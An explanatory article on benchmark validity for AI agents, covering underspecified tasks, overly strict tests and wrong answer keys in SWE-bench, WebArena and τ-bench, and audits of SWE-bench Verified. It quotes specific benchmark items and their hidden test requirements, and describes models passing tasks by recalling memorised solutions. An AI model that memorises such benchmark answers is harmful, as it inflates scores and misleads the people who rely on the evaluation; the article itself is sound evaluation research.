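# Underspecified tasks in agent benchmarks and misattributed agent failures

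## How a benchmark turns a task statement into a pass or a fail

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a terminal, a web browser or a booking system. Researchers measure agents with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a program that marks each result right or wrong. An agent's score is the share of tasks it passes. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and researchers read the failed runs to find out what agents are still bad at. If the program rejects a sound result, the agent loses a point, and anyone who studies its failures will count a mistake it never made.

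A benchmark task has four parts. The task statement is everything the agent is told about what it should do, including any policy document. The environment is where the agent works, such as a code repository, a group of websites or a company database. The answer key, which the agent does not see, defines a good result through a set of tests, an expected answer or a target state for a database. The scoring rule compares the agent's result with the key and returns a pass or a fail. People often write the statement and the key at different times and for different purposes, so the two may not match.

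### Three scoring designs

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) in 12 popular Python projects. They kept accepted pull requests that resolved a GitHub issue (a bug report or feature request) and changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests before and after each change and kept only the 2,294 tasks in which at least one test went from failing to passing.

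The agent receives the issue text, which averages 195 words, and the code as it stood before the fix, which averages 438,000 lines. It does not see the tests or the reference solution, which is the original human code change, called the gold patch. The scoring program applies the agent's edit and runs two sets of tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the fail-to-pass tests check whether the edit solves the issue, and the pass-to-pass tests check whether it has broken anything else. The agent passes the task only if every test in both sets passes. The median task has 51 pass-to-pass tests.

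Jimenez and colleagues consider it an advantage that an agent may solve an issue in a way the original developer never considered. But the agent's solution must still pass the tests. Filtering confirms that the old code fails them and the reference solution passes, but not that a different correct solution would pass. Users also tend to write an issue before anyone has settled on a fix, whereas the tests in these tasks came with the fix.

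*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) has 812 tasks that an agent carries out in a web browser, on websites that researchers can host themselves: an online shop, a discussion forum, a site for shared software projects, and the back office of an online store, along with a map and some reference works. The task statement is usually a single sentence. If the task is a question, the scoring program compares the agent's answer with a stored one. It may require an identical string, require that the answer contain certain words, or use GPT-4 to judge whether the two answers mean the same thing. Some questions have no answer on the sites, and for these the stored answer is "N/A".

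If the task is to find a page or change something, a short program locates the relevant page or database entry and checks it for the required content. One task is to post a question about whether the user needs a car in NYC. The program fetches the latest post and checks that its address belongs to the "nyc" forum and that its text contains "a car in NYC". An agent that asked the same forum whether a car is necessary in New York City would fail, even though it did roughly what the user wanted.

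τ-bench, which the company Sierra developed, imitates customer service. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, wrote 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. (A successor, τ³-bench, has 375 tasks in four domains, according to Harbor's *sierra-research/tau3-bench* listing.) The agent gets a policy document and a set of tools that read and write a database. It then talks with a simulated user, a second language model that plays the customer and follows a scenario hidden from the agent. In one scenario the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If only one of these is possible, she prefers whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The key contains one change to the database, the return of the bottle with a refund to a particular credit card, and two strings, "54.04" and "41.64", that must appear in the agent's messages.

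The score is a product of two factors, each zero or one:

r = r_action × r_output

The first factor is one if the final database is identical to the target database, and the second is one if the agent's messages contain all the required strings. The conversation can otherwise take any course. This rule works only if each scenario permits exactly one correct final database. To meet that condition, Yao and colleagues wrote a scenario, ran an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo on it, reworded the scenario where the run exposed an ambiguity, and repeated this until they were satisfied. They also ran every retail task more than 40 times and inspected those with zero or low success rates. They give the example of a scenario that doesn't state a preferred payment method. The simulated user may then answer differently from one run to the next, and the final database changes with the answer.

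### Three kinds of defect, two of which overlap

A task is underspecified when its answer key requires something nobody could reasonably infer from the statement and the environment. Suppose the statement is "add a command that exports the customer list", the hidden test opens a CSV file, and nothing in the repository indicates which file format to use. An agent that correctly exports the list as JSON would fail the test.

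An overly strict test rejects correct solutions because it requires a particular implementation detail. Suppose a function should raise an error when it receives a negative amount, but the test accepts only the message "Amount must be >= 0". An agent fails if its code raises the right error with the message "Negative amounts are not allowed".

A wrong answer key contradicts the task statement, the policy or the facts of the environment. Suppose a shop's policy allows refunds for 30 days, a customer asks for one on day 12, and the stored target database contains no refund. An agent that follows the policy and issues the refund fails, while one that wrongly refuses passes. A Princeton leaderboard page, *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)*, lists 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks as having known issues, including incorrect keys.

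The wrong key differs somewhat from the other two defects, because adding detail to the statement cannot fix it. The underspecified task and the overly strict test are harder to tell apart. The CSV test can be called overly strict because it rejects a perfectly good export, and the error-message task can be called underspecified because its statement never gave the wording. A benchmark developer could fix either task by adding a sentence to the statement or by loosening the test. The remaining difference is whether the requester would care. Someone who needed CSV would be annoyed to get JSON, but hardly anyone minds how an error message is phrased.

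A task can have both an underspecified statement and an overly specific test. In the SWE-bench task scikit-learn-14520, a user reports that a function in a machine-learning library accepts a parameter called `copy` but ignores it, and asks whether they are missing something. An agent could reasonably make the parameter work. The project's developers instead decided to deprecate it, and the hidden test passes only if the code raises a deprecation warning with one exact text, including the version numbers in which the change happens. The developers arrived at that text in a discussion that the agent cannot read. OpenAI presents the task as an example of an overly specific test and also notes that the issue text does not convey the requirement. When OpenAI screened the benchmark, its annotators flagged 38.3% of tasks for the statement and 61.1% for the tests. The screening removed 68.3% of tasks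 in all, so at least 31% must have been flagged for both.

### When the missing detail is the agent's problem

Real requests always leave things out, and an agent that needed every detail spelled out would be of little use, so a missing detail does not by itself make a task defective. A task should count as underspecified if it depends on a requirement that a competent person with the same access as the agent could not find out, either by reading the environment or by asking. If that person could find it out, the task is fair and the agent should have done so too.

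OpenAI's instructions tell annotators to imagine an experienced software engineer who has the issue text and the full codebase but cannot ask for clarification. Annotators give an issue a 1 if there are "some blanks to fill in" but a sensible interpretation exists, and a 2 if it is vague and leaves room for ambiguity. OpenAI treated a 1 as minor and a 2 as grounds for removing the task.

The environment often supplies details that the task statement leaves out. If the repository in the export example already had six export commands that all wrote CSV, a competent engineer would write CSV too, and an agent that chose JSON would have made a mistake. Similarly, *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) reports that grading criteria a model writes from the issue text alone are often underspecified, and that they become more specific when the model first explores the repository.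 A reviewer who reads only the statement will therefore call too many tasks underspecified. In WebArena's car question, the statement does not name the "nyc" forum either, but an agent can find it by looking through the site.

In SWE-bench and WebArena, the agent has nobody to ask about missing details, but in τ-bench it can ask the simulated user. It can therefore learn a preference that appears only in the hidden scenario, so failing it for guessing the payment method without asking is fair. If the scenario contains no preference, the simulated user will make one up, and the reply carries no information about the answer key.

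Ambiguity that an agent can be expected to resolve is different from missing information, though both look like a gap in the statement. An agent that misreads a clear enough statement makes a misinterpretation error, while one that understands the task but carries it out wrongly makes an execution error. People make both kinds of error. Zhou and colleagues had five computer science students attempt 170 WebArena tasks, and the students completed 78.24% of them. The researchers attributed half of the failures to misread requests, incomplete answers and incomplete actions, such as giving the travel distance when the task called for travel time. Because people can fail even a clearly stated task like that one, the human success rate can't be used to estimate how many tasks are sound.

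The criterion classifies tasks rather than individual runs, so an agent can still fail a defective task through its own error. An agent that submits crashing code for the `copy` issue has failed, whatever the hidden test contains. A failure is false only if the agent did what the statement required and still scored zero.

### How a task defect becomes an agent error

In an invented retail task modeled on τ-bench, a customer wants to return a kettle. The shop's policy allows a refund to either the original credit card or a gift card the customer already has. The task writer intended the credit card and put it in the answer key, but forgot to put it in the simulated user's scenario. The agent looks up the order, confirms that the kettle qualifies, and asks where the refund should go. The simulated user has no instruction about this and replies that the gift card will do. The agent sends the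 refund there. The final database differs from the target in one field, so r_action is zero, which makes the whole score zero.

An analyst later wants to know why the agent fails retail tasks, and compares the log of the run with the key. The agent called the right tool for the right order and item, but used a different payment method from the one in the key. The analyst records "wrong action", or more precisely "wrong argument", and adds the run to a table of agent errors. The agent's action did differ from the key, but the analyst has assumed that the agent could have determined the correct payment method from the information available to it. Comparing the run with the key cannot test that assumption.

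An analyst who also reads the scenario can catch the problem. Yao and colleagues reviewed 40 failed runs of a GPT-4o agent on the retail tasks this way. They traced 4 to a typo or ambiguity in the user's instructions, which they then fixed, and the other 36 to the agent. About 55% of those 36 were wrong arguments or wrong information given to the customer. The 4 matter more than their number suggests, because the tasks had already been through the rounds of rewording and retrying. Those rounds were best at catching tasks on which the agent nearly always failed. In the kettle task, the simulated user might choose the credit card half the time, and the resulting middling success rate would make the agent look inconsistent.

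The reviewers had written the tasks themselves, so they knew what each scenario was supposed to mean. Most later analysts have less information, and some use a language model to assign fault. Sierra distributes a tool with τ-bench that attributes each failed run to the user, the agent or the environment, and then picks a type of fault, such as the wrong tool or a wrong tool argument. The documentation warns that the labels may be inaccurate. The tool has no category for a fault in the answer key, so the model would have to classify such a fault under the environment or wrongly attribute it to the user or the agent.

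Analysts can misread SWE-bench runs in the same way. They see a failing test and an edit that differs from the reference solution, and it looks as if the agent misunderstood the issue. For the `copy` task, an analyst might record "failed to deprecate the parameter", which is accurate but is not evidence about the agent's ability.

### Task validity and outcome validity

Benchmark researchers have a more general vocabulary for these faults. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, proposed the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a list of checks for people who build or use agent benchmarks. It rests on two conditions. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the capability that the benchmark is supposed to measure. Outcome validity means that the result of the evaluation truly indicates whether the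 agent succeeded. Together they form a chain:

capability ⇔ task success ⇔ positive evaluation result

Each link can break in two directions. One produces a false pass, a run that passes although the agent did not properly do the task. τ-bench contains requests that the agent should refuse, and an agent that does nothing passes on those without understanding the airline's rules. Zhu and colleagues treat this as a failure of task validity. An incorrect code change that passes weak tests is also a false pass, but it is a failure of outcome validity. False failures are the reverse. An underspecified task breaks the first link, because even a fully capable agent can succeed only by luck. An overly strict test breaks the second, because it gives a negative result when the agent has succeeded. The `copy` task fits both descriptions, so it could be classified as either. *Automating ML for Science*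 (2026), which tests agents on scientific machine-learning problems, also uses task validity and outcome validity to review its own design.

Some items on the checklist are aimed at false failures. Developers should verify the answer key and the task set-up, provide a solver that completes each task automatically, and look into easy tasks that agents consistently fail. When the key is a database state, it should include every state that a successful agent could reach. Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks and found problems with task validity in seven and with outcome validity in seven. WebArena lost points because nobody had fully checked its tasks for ambiguity or guaranteed that the annotated answers were correct.

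Their passing marks deserve some caution. τ-bench passed the checks on its answer key and on solvability because its own paper describes manual verification, yet the Princeton page lists nearly half of the airline tasks as having known issues. SWE-bench Verified, the 500-task subset that OpenAI's annotators had screened, passed the solvability check because each task comes from a real issue and the pull request that resolved it. The `copy` task also comes from such an issue and pull request. A reference solution that passes the tests shows that someone who knew the project's decision could satisfy them. It does not show whether an engineer with only the issue and the code could have done so. To find that out, somebody has to read the statement and judge the tests against it.

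## Expert screening of the original SWE-bench tasks

In 2024 OpenAI paid for this kind of reading on a large scale to produce SWE-bench Verified. It wanted to use the benchmark in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking dangerous capabilities in its models. Skill at software tasks was then one of several signs that a model had reached "Medium" risk in the Model Autonomy category. False failures make a model look less capable than it is, and underestimating a dangerous capability is worse than overestimating it. OpenAI had found tasks that seemed hard or impossible to solve, and suspected that SWE-bench scores were systematically too low.

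### How the annotators judged a task

OpenAI drew 1,699 tasks at random from the 2,294 and recruited 93 developers with Python experience to read them. Its engineers first labeled 50 tasks carefully, and every candidate had to pass a test based on these. Three annotators then judged each task separately. The annotators were not necessarily experts in the projects, but they had time to get to know each codebase.

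Each annotator rated the statement and the tests from 0 to 3. A statement scored 0 if it was clear what a successful solution required, and 3 if the request was almost impossible to understand. For the tests, the annotator judged whether all reasonable solutions would pass. Tests scored 0 if they covered every possible solution, 1 if they might reject some unusual solutions, 2 if they might reject some perfectly reasonable ones, and 3 if they were too narrow or too broad, or checked for something other than what the issue was about. Annotators also explained each rating in writing, estimated how long an experienced engineer would need for the task, reported any other major problem, and rated their own confidence.

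OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* asks annotators to get familiar with the original pull request, then rate the issue text as if they had never seen the solution. This is hard to do. Annotators may find a vague issue clear because they know the answer, or find a reasonable one vague because they have noticed how many choices the developers made.

OpenAI took the highest of the three labels on each question. It removed a task if either label was 2 or above, or if an annotator had reported another major problem. Under this rule, OpenAI flagged 38.3% of tasks for the statement and 61.1% for the tests, and removed 68.3% in all. These percentages don't translate directly into false failures. A 2 for the tests means that some reasonable solution would fail, but an agent may write one that passes.

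About 539 tasks passed the screening. To reach 500, OpenAI kept as many as possible of the tasks estimated to take more than an hour and chose the rest at random. In the final set, 196 tasks were estimated to take under 15 minutes and 45 to take over an hour. According to Brand and Denain (2025) in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a review for the research organization Epoch AI, only three of those 45 are in the longest category, over four hours.

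### The `copy` task under the rubric

OpenAI's screening instructions use scikit-learn-14520 as an example of a task that scores 2 for its statement and 3 for its tests. The issue concerns a `copy` parameter that is ignored. An agent must first decide whether this is a bug or intended behavior. If it is a bug, the two obvious repairs are to make the parameter work or remove it. The developers instead kept accepting and ignoring the parameter, and added a deprecation warning that the hidden test checks for.

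Even if an agent decided on such a warning, it would still have to guess the developers' exact wording, though it could perhaps work out the version numbers from the repository and earlier deprecations. OpenAI describes the task as nearly impossible for an agent, which seems right.

A clearer issue would have removed only some of these obstacles. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026), a reanalysis of OpenAI's labels by researchers at Zhejiang University, discusses another task, django-15869, in which the issue explicitly asks for the template filter `length_is` to be deprecated. But the test again checks the exact wording of the warning, which the issue does not give, and the annotators judged the tests inadequate. Tasks like this help explain why annotators flagged so many more tests than statements, since people who write good issues describe the behavior they want, and few would think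 to specify the text of a warning.

### What taking the highest of three labels does

Under OpenAI's rule, one annotator out of three is enough to remove a task. Suppose that each annotator wrongly flags 10% of sound tasks, and that their mistakes are independent. The chance that a sound task gets at least one flag is

1 − 0.9³ = 0.271

so the rule removes 27.1% of sound tasks. A majority vote would remove only 2.8%. The annotators also had two questions on which to make this mistake. If all six judgments are independent, 46.9% of sound tasks go. Real mistakes are probably not independent, because a confusing issue can mislead all three people at once, and in that case the losses are smaller.

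This rule misses few real defects. If each annotator notices a real defect 60% of the time, all three miss it in 6.4% of cases, whereas a majority vote would miss it in 35.2%. OpenAI chose the rule because a problem is easy to overlook, and says the filter is probably overzealous. This was sensible for its purpose, since it had more tasks than it needed, but it makes 38.3% and 61.1% misleading when people quote them as the share of SWE-bench tasks that are defective.

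OpenAI released all the labels, so others could check how often the annotators agreed. If ratings of 0 and 1 count as a pass and ratings of 2 and 3 as a flag, all three annotators agreed on 1,110 of the 1,699 statements and on 981 of the test suites, according to the counts in *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?*. Most of that agreement was on passes. All three annotators flagged only 61 of the roughly 650 statements that at least one had flagged, and 321 of the roughly 1,040 test suites that at least one had flagged.

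*SPICE* (Bhatia, Oliva and colleagues, 2025) measured agreement among OpenAI's annotators with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.67. The annotators reached 0.41 for the tests and 0.24 for the statements, though the paper gives the second figure as 0.21 elsewhere.

With these numbers it is possible to estimate what a majority vote would have done. Alpha is defined as

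α = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the share of annotator pairs who disagree and D_e is the share expected if the flags fell at random. A split vote among three people always contains two disagreeing pairs out of three. The annotators split on 589 statements, so D_o is 2/3 × 589/1,699, or 0.231. An alpha of 0.24 then makes D_e 0.304. For a yes-or-no label D_e is about 2p(1 − p), where p is the average rate of flagging, so p is about 19%. That comes to some 950 flags in total. After subtracting the three flags on each of the 61 unanimous statements, about 770 flags remain for 589 statements, which means that about 180 statements had two flags and 410 had one. The calculation assumes that Bhatia and colleagues used the same two-way labels for OpenAI's data as they did for their own. Allowing for rounding and for their two values of alpha, the results are as follows:

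| Rule for flagging a task | Statement | Tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one of three annotators (OpenAI's rule) | 38.3% | 61.1% |
| At least two of three (estimate) | 11–15% | 35–41% |
| All three | 3.6% | 18.9% |

The number of statements that count as flagged depends almost entirely on the rule for combining the annotators' flags, because most flagged statements had a flag from only one of the three annotators. Still, all three flagged the same statement 61 times, compared with about 11 if they had placed the same number of flags at random, so the flags aren't just noise. The evidence against the tests is much stronger, because even a majority vote would flag more than a third of them.

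Language models that judge the same issue texts also flag far fewer of them. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich et al., 2026) compared several models with OpenAI's verdicts, which used the highest label any annotator gave. GPT-5.2 flagged 18% of the statements that OpenAI's rule had flagged, and Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 16%. When these models flagged a statement, at least one annotator had usually flagged it too (80% and 83% of the time, respectively). This is consistent with many of the human flags being marginal calls by one person, although the models may also be too lenient.

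Better annotators might not have agreed much more. Bhatia and colleagues applied OpenAI's rubric to 840 tasks from another collection, SWE-Gym, with a team of seven software engineering researchers and two people per task. They spent a week calibrating on OpenAI's published labels and then met at least weekly to discuss conflicts. In seven weeks their alpha never reached 0.67 for either question. Agreement on tests was worst in the week when they worked on SQLGlot, a project whose domain they didn't know well. An annotator who doesn't know a project's conventions can't tell which gaps in an issue those conventions would fill. (Bhatia and colleagues also write that a moderator settled disagreements for OpenAI. OpenAI's own account mentions no moderator, only the highest-label rule.)

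Later projects that used OpenAI's guidelines removed a smaller share of tasks. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), which covers seven other programming languages, had two annotators label each task and then agree on one label. It kept 1,632 of 2,456 tasks, dropping about a third. *MobileDev-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of mobile app issues, excluded 15.5% of its 541 candidates because of the problem statement, 18.3% because of the tests, and 24.8% overall. The rule for combining labels probably explains part of the gap, but the tasks and some of the criteria also differ.

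The screening also passed some defective tasks. The Zhejiang researchers rechecked the tasks that all three annotators had passed and discarded 34 statements, mainly because key information was available only through an external link, which the agent is not supposed to need. They also discarded 148 of about 660 test suites, mainly because the tests required an exact error message that was not in the issue. Agents may have been able to guess some of those messages from the code. If most could not be guessed, adding the discarded suites to the majority-vote estimate would bring the share of defective test suites to nearly half. Some of these tasks probably ended up in the final 500, and OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* later reported defects that the company's screening had missed.

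### What the rise in GPT-4o's score shows

OpenAI also found that GPT-4o, run with the best open-source scaffold, Agentless, solved 16% of the original SWE-bench and 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified. (A scaffold is software that lets a model work on a repository.) OpenAI took this as support for its suspicion that the original benchmark understated what models could do.

Assuming that the samples are representative, the two scores imply that GPT-4o solved some of the removed tasks. If it had solved none, all its successes would have been among the 31.7% of tasks that were kept, and it would have scored about 50% on those instead of 33.2%. It must have solved about 8% of the removed tasks, and these successes were roughly a third of its total on the original benchmark. Some of the removed tasks were presumably sound. In others, GPT-4o may have chosen the solution that the tests happened to accept,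 or remembered the original fix, since the repositories are public and OpenAI considers contamination likely.

The screening clearly kept easier tasks, which alone may have been enough to raise any model's score. Annotators estimated that 77.8% of the 1,699 tasks would take less than an hour, compared with 91% of the final 500. OpenAI kept as many of the longer tasks as it could, so the 45 in the final set are probably nearly all of those that passed the screening, out of about 377. That is a pass rate of 12%, compared with about 37% for the shorter tasks. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* found a similar pattern in its reanalysis. The reference solution averages 78 changed lines for tasks where all three annotators flagged the tests, compared with 14 for tasks where all three passed them and the researchers agreed.

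The shift from tasks of over an hour to shorter ones accounts for less than 3 points of the 17-point rise, even if GPT-4o solved none of the longer tasks in the original benchmark. In that case, it must have solved 20.6% of the shorter tasks to score 16% overall. With 91% short tasks instead of 77.8%, it would score 18.7%. A shift within the shorter tasks, towards those of under 15 minutes, could explain more of the rise.

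OpenAI's reply to the objection also addresses that shift. It split the tasks into bands by estimated time and, within each band, averaged the scores of all the scaffolds it had tested. Scores within the bands rose between SWE-bench and SWE-bench Verified, most clearly in the two easiest bands, which contain most of the tasks. If the screening had only changed the mix of easy and hard tasks, scores within a band would have stayed the same, as they appeared to between SWE-bench and SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset designed to be easier.

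This is a good argument against the crude version of the objection, but it doesn't show that the removed tasks were impossible. The instructions tell annotators to estimate the time as though someone had already cleared up any serious ambiguity in the issue, so the estimate leaves out the work of figuring out what the user wants. A 15-minute fix that is plainly stated therefore belongs in the same band as one where the engineer has to infer the desired behavior from the surrounding code. If one cautious annotator flags the second task, it is removed and the band's average score rises, even though the task was fair and the agents failed it through their own fault. The rise within bands shows that the removed tasks were harder for the agents than the ones that stayed. Some of that extra difficulty came from defects like the one in the `copy` task and some from gaps that a better agent would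 have filled, but the scores don't show how much came from each.

The bands are also rough. Brand and Denain report a small check by METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, in which engineers took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes to fix four issues from the under-15-minute band. The sample is small, but if errors of that size are common, each band still mixes easy and hard tasks, and the screening could have favored the easy ones within it.

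If the screening made the benchmark somewhat too easy, that matters less for the Preparedness Framework, where overestimating a model's capability errs on the side of caution, than for anyone who reads the score as a measure of everyday software work. Brand and Denain point out that the screening favors clearly written issues with an unambiguous solution, and that real engineers often have neither.

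### A smaller hand count in SWE-bench Lite

Meanwhile, Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) had classified all 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite by hand for *Agentless*, using the issue description and the project developers' fix. Agentless is a fixed procedure in which a language model locates the code to change, writes candidate fixes and tests them, but does not choose its own next steps as an agent would.

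Xia and colleagues found that 10.0% of the task descriptions in SWE-bench Lite did not contain enough information. In some of these tasks, the tests required a function name or an error message that the description never mentioned. In others, the description allowed several readings, or outlined two possible solutions of which only one would pass. The creators of Lite had said that their filtering removed tasks with unstated error messages, but Xia and colleagues still found some.

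The 10.0% figure is much closer to the majority-vote estimate for OpenAI's statements than to the published 38.3%. The comparison is loose because Lite had already been filtered, and because Xia and colleagues count unstated names and messages as a fault of the description, while OpenAI's rubric would treat them mainly as a fault of the tests. The second difference should make Xia and colleagues' figure the higher one.

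A further 5.0% of descriptions proposed a solution that differed from the developers' fix. Xia and colleagues call these misleading, since a tool can go wrong by following the suggestion. The task is at fault if the tests reject a suggestion that would have solved the user's problem. But if the user had misdiagnosed the bug, an agent should notice, as a competent engineer would.

The descriptions could also make a task too easy. In 4.3% of tasks the description contained the exact fix, and in another 9.7% it spelled out all the steps in words. Xia and colleagues removed the tasks with too little information, a misleading solution or the exact fix, which left 249. On these, the score of Agentless with GPT-4o rose from 32.00% to 33.73%, and that of the top-ranked tool, CodeStory Aide, rose from 43.00% to 45.78%. A few tools scored lower, including SWE-agent with GPT-4, which fell from 18.00%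 to 16.87%. The ranking stayed roughly the same.

These changes are much smaller than the doubling that OpenAI reported, partly because Xia and colleagues removed 17% of the tasks, while OpenAI removed 68%. Xia and colleagues also removed tasks whose issue gave away the fix, which tends to lower the score and offset the gain from removing defective tasks. Agentless had solved 12 of the 51 removed tasks, and up to 13 had the fix written in the issue.

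## Audits of the tasks that coding agents keep failing

By early 2026, scores on SWE-bench Verified were rising slowly. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score went from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks. In 2024 its annotators had reviewed a random sample of SWE-bench, but this time it chose the tasks that one of its own models kept failing.

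### What engineers found in 138 tasks

OpenAI ran its model o3 on the benchmark 64 times and selected the 138 tasks that o3 did not consistently solve. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each task. If one of them flagged a problem, another team checked it. Unlike in 2024, a single overcautious reviewer could not cause a task to be judged faulty.

The reviewers found defects in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). OpenAI called the tests in 49 tasks (35.5%) narrow because they enforced particular implementation details, and those in 26 tasks (18.8%) wide because they checked for functionality that the issue did not mention. The other 7 tasks (5.1%) had miscellaneous faults.

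One example of a narrow test is in pylint-4551. Pylint checks Python code, and its pyreverse tool draws class diagrams. A user complains that pyreverse ignores type hints, and would like `a: str = None` to appear in the diagram as something like `a : String`. Pylint's developers wrote a new helper function for this, `get_annotation`, and the hidden test file imports it by name. If an agent puts the same logic in a function called `read_type_hint`, Python can't load the test file, and every test in it fails. An analyst who sees only the import error could easily mistake it for a careless programming error.

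sympy-18199 has wide tests. SymPy is a mathematics library, and its function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` looks for whole numbers x that satisfy

xⁿ ≡ a (mod p)

which means that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. The issue reports that the function misses a root when a is a multiple of p. In `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)`, for example, a is 289, which leaves a remainder of 0, so x = 0 is a root, but the function doesn't return it. The agent has to add this case. However, the developers' pull request resolved three issues at once and also made the function work when p is not prime. The hidden tests cover all three issues, while the task statement contains only one. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the missing root correctly and then failed the tests for the other two issues.

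### How much of the benchmark is defective

The 82 defective tasks are 59.4% of those audited but only 16.4% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark*, a news report on the audit, wrongly gave 59.4% as the share of the whole benchmark. Tasks that a strong model keeps failing are much more likely to be defective than the rest, and the better the model, the larger the share of its remaining failures that come from defective tasks.

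The 16.4% figure is a lower bound for the full set because the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks. o3 solved those tasks consistently, so their tests can't reject most correct solutions, but they may still reject some.

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) later audited all 500 tasks. Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read each issue with its hidden tests and judged whether every reasonable fix would pass. A task counted as defective only if both models flagged it, which happened for 117 tasks, or 23%. The models flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the top 30 leaderboard submissions had solved, but only 5% of those that at least 90% had solved. If 5% of the 362 tasks that OpenAI did not audit are also defective, OpenAI's total rises to about 100 tasks, or 20%.

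Aggarwal and Hu checked the two models on tasks that people had already judged. The models flagged 89% of 112 defective tasks and 4% of 94 sound ones. These were clear cases, so the models are probably less accurate on borderline tasks. The models also couldn't see the repository, so they may have flagged details that an agent could have found there.

Both figures are well above the 5–10% that Brand and Denain estimated earlier for Epoch AI. They also started from failures, taking 85 tasks that none of the top five submissions had solved. They inspected 40 and judged 14 (35%) invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 tasks gives 6% of the benchmark, and including tasks that only one or two submissions had solved raises this to 10%. They aimed to be strict so that the result would be an upper bound. For instance, they rejected a task whose issue mentions negative hours because the tests also cover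 negative minutes, which a competent engineer might well have considered.

Chance probably doesn't explain the gap. A rate of 35% in a sample of 40 is compatible with a true rate of roughly 22% to 50%, which is still below OpenAI's 59.4%. Brand and Denain's tasks should also have contained more defects, since all five submissions had failed them, whereas o3 may have occasionally solved some of OpenAI's 138 tasks. The reviewers must have judged differently, and OpenAI used more reviewers per task and added a second check. Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still cites the estimate of 5–10%, which looks too low.

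### Grading failed solutions again with looser tests

Aggarwal and Hu checked whether tests that reviewers had called too strict were rejecting correct solutions. They collected 2,186 failed agent solutions to the flagged tasks from the top 30 submissions. All of these solutions had passed the regression tests and failed only tests of the new behavior. Claude Opus 5.5 then loosened the tests without seeing any of these solutions. The new tests still had to fail on the unfixed code and accept both the reference solution and the agents' solutions that had passed before. Of the failed solutions, 61% passed the looser tests.

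The task in django-11790 is to make a login form tell the browser the maximum length of a username again. The original test required the number 255 and rejected solutions that stored the text "255", although both produce the same web page. After the test was changed, 22 of the 23 solutions that had failed passed.

Loosening any test allows more solutions to pass, including wrong ones. As a control, Aggarwal and Hu had the model loosen one requirement in each of 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed solutions to those tasks then passed. Most of the solutions that passed were for five tasks. In four of these tasks, the solutions they inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one, so the original tests had correctly rejected them. Some of the 61% are presumably wrong in the same way. If all of the 61% were correct, each of the top 30 submissions would gain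 between 33 and 60 tasks, which Aggarwal and Hu treat as an upper bound.

### How contamination hides a missing requirement

Models do pass some of the 82 defective tasks in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company's reviewers had considered almost impossible. If all 31 are among the 82, they added 6.2 percentage points to the model's score. If no model could pass any of the 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, close to the best score of 80.9%.

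In one of the 31, django-14725, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 wrote that `edit_only` was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", identified the repository as a development version of Django 4.1, and added the parameter. The name appears in Django's public release notes, so the model could have learned it without seeing the benchmark.

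The pass makes the task look sound. An agent that hasn't memorized Django's release notes could write a working feature under another name and fail the tests, and an analyst would conclude that it was worse at programming than GPT-5.2. Contamination also weakens any audit that covers only the tasks a model failed, because a task drops out once that model has memorized what the tests require. As models memorize more of these projects, such audits will find fewer defects even though the tasks haven't changed.

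OpenAI also checked how much models had memorized about the tasks. It gave GPT-5 each task's description, reference solution and tests, and up to 15 turns to get the same details out of GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. All three reproduced the reference solution or exact parts of the description for some tasks. Given only the task ID django-11099, Gemini returned details of the description, the corrected code and its line numbers.

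This shows that the models can recall solutions, but it doesn't show that recall explains all 31 passes. OpenAI quotes GPT-5.2's reasoning for only one of them. In other tasks, the model may have guessed the required detail or inferred it from code the reviewers overlooked. Aggarwal and Hu found that, on average, 31% of the top 30 submissions solve a flagged task, compared with 88% for other tasks. They can't say how many of the passes on flagged tasks come from memory. They propose asking models to produce the missing details from the issue, with and without the repository, and comparing models released at different times.

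### SWE-Bench Pro and the July audit

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark from Scale AI. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, 731 of which are public. The tasks are larger than those in SWE-bench, with reference solutions that average 107 lines across four files. The public tasks come from projects with copyleft licenses, which Deng and colleagues expected to discourage companies from training on the code.

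They also tried to prevent defects like the one in pylint-4551. A task statement has a description of the problem, a list of requirements and, where needed, an interface section. The requirements draw on the hidden tests, so if a test checks for an exact log message, they include it. The interface section lists the functions and classes that the tests use, which for pylint-4551 would have included `get_annotation`. Reviewers also removed tests that were irrelevant to the description or too broad. Without the requirements and interface, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%.

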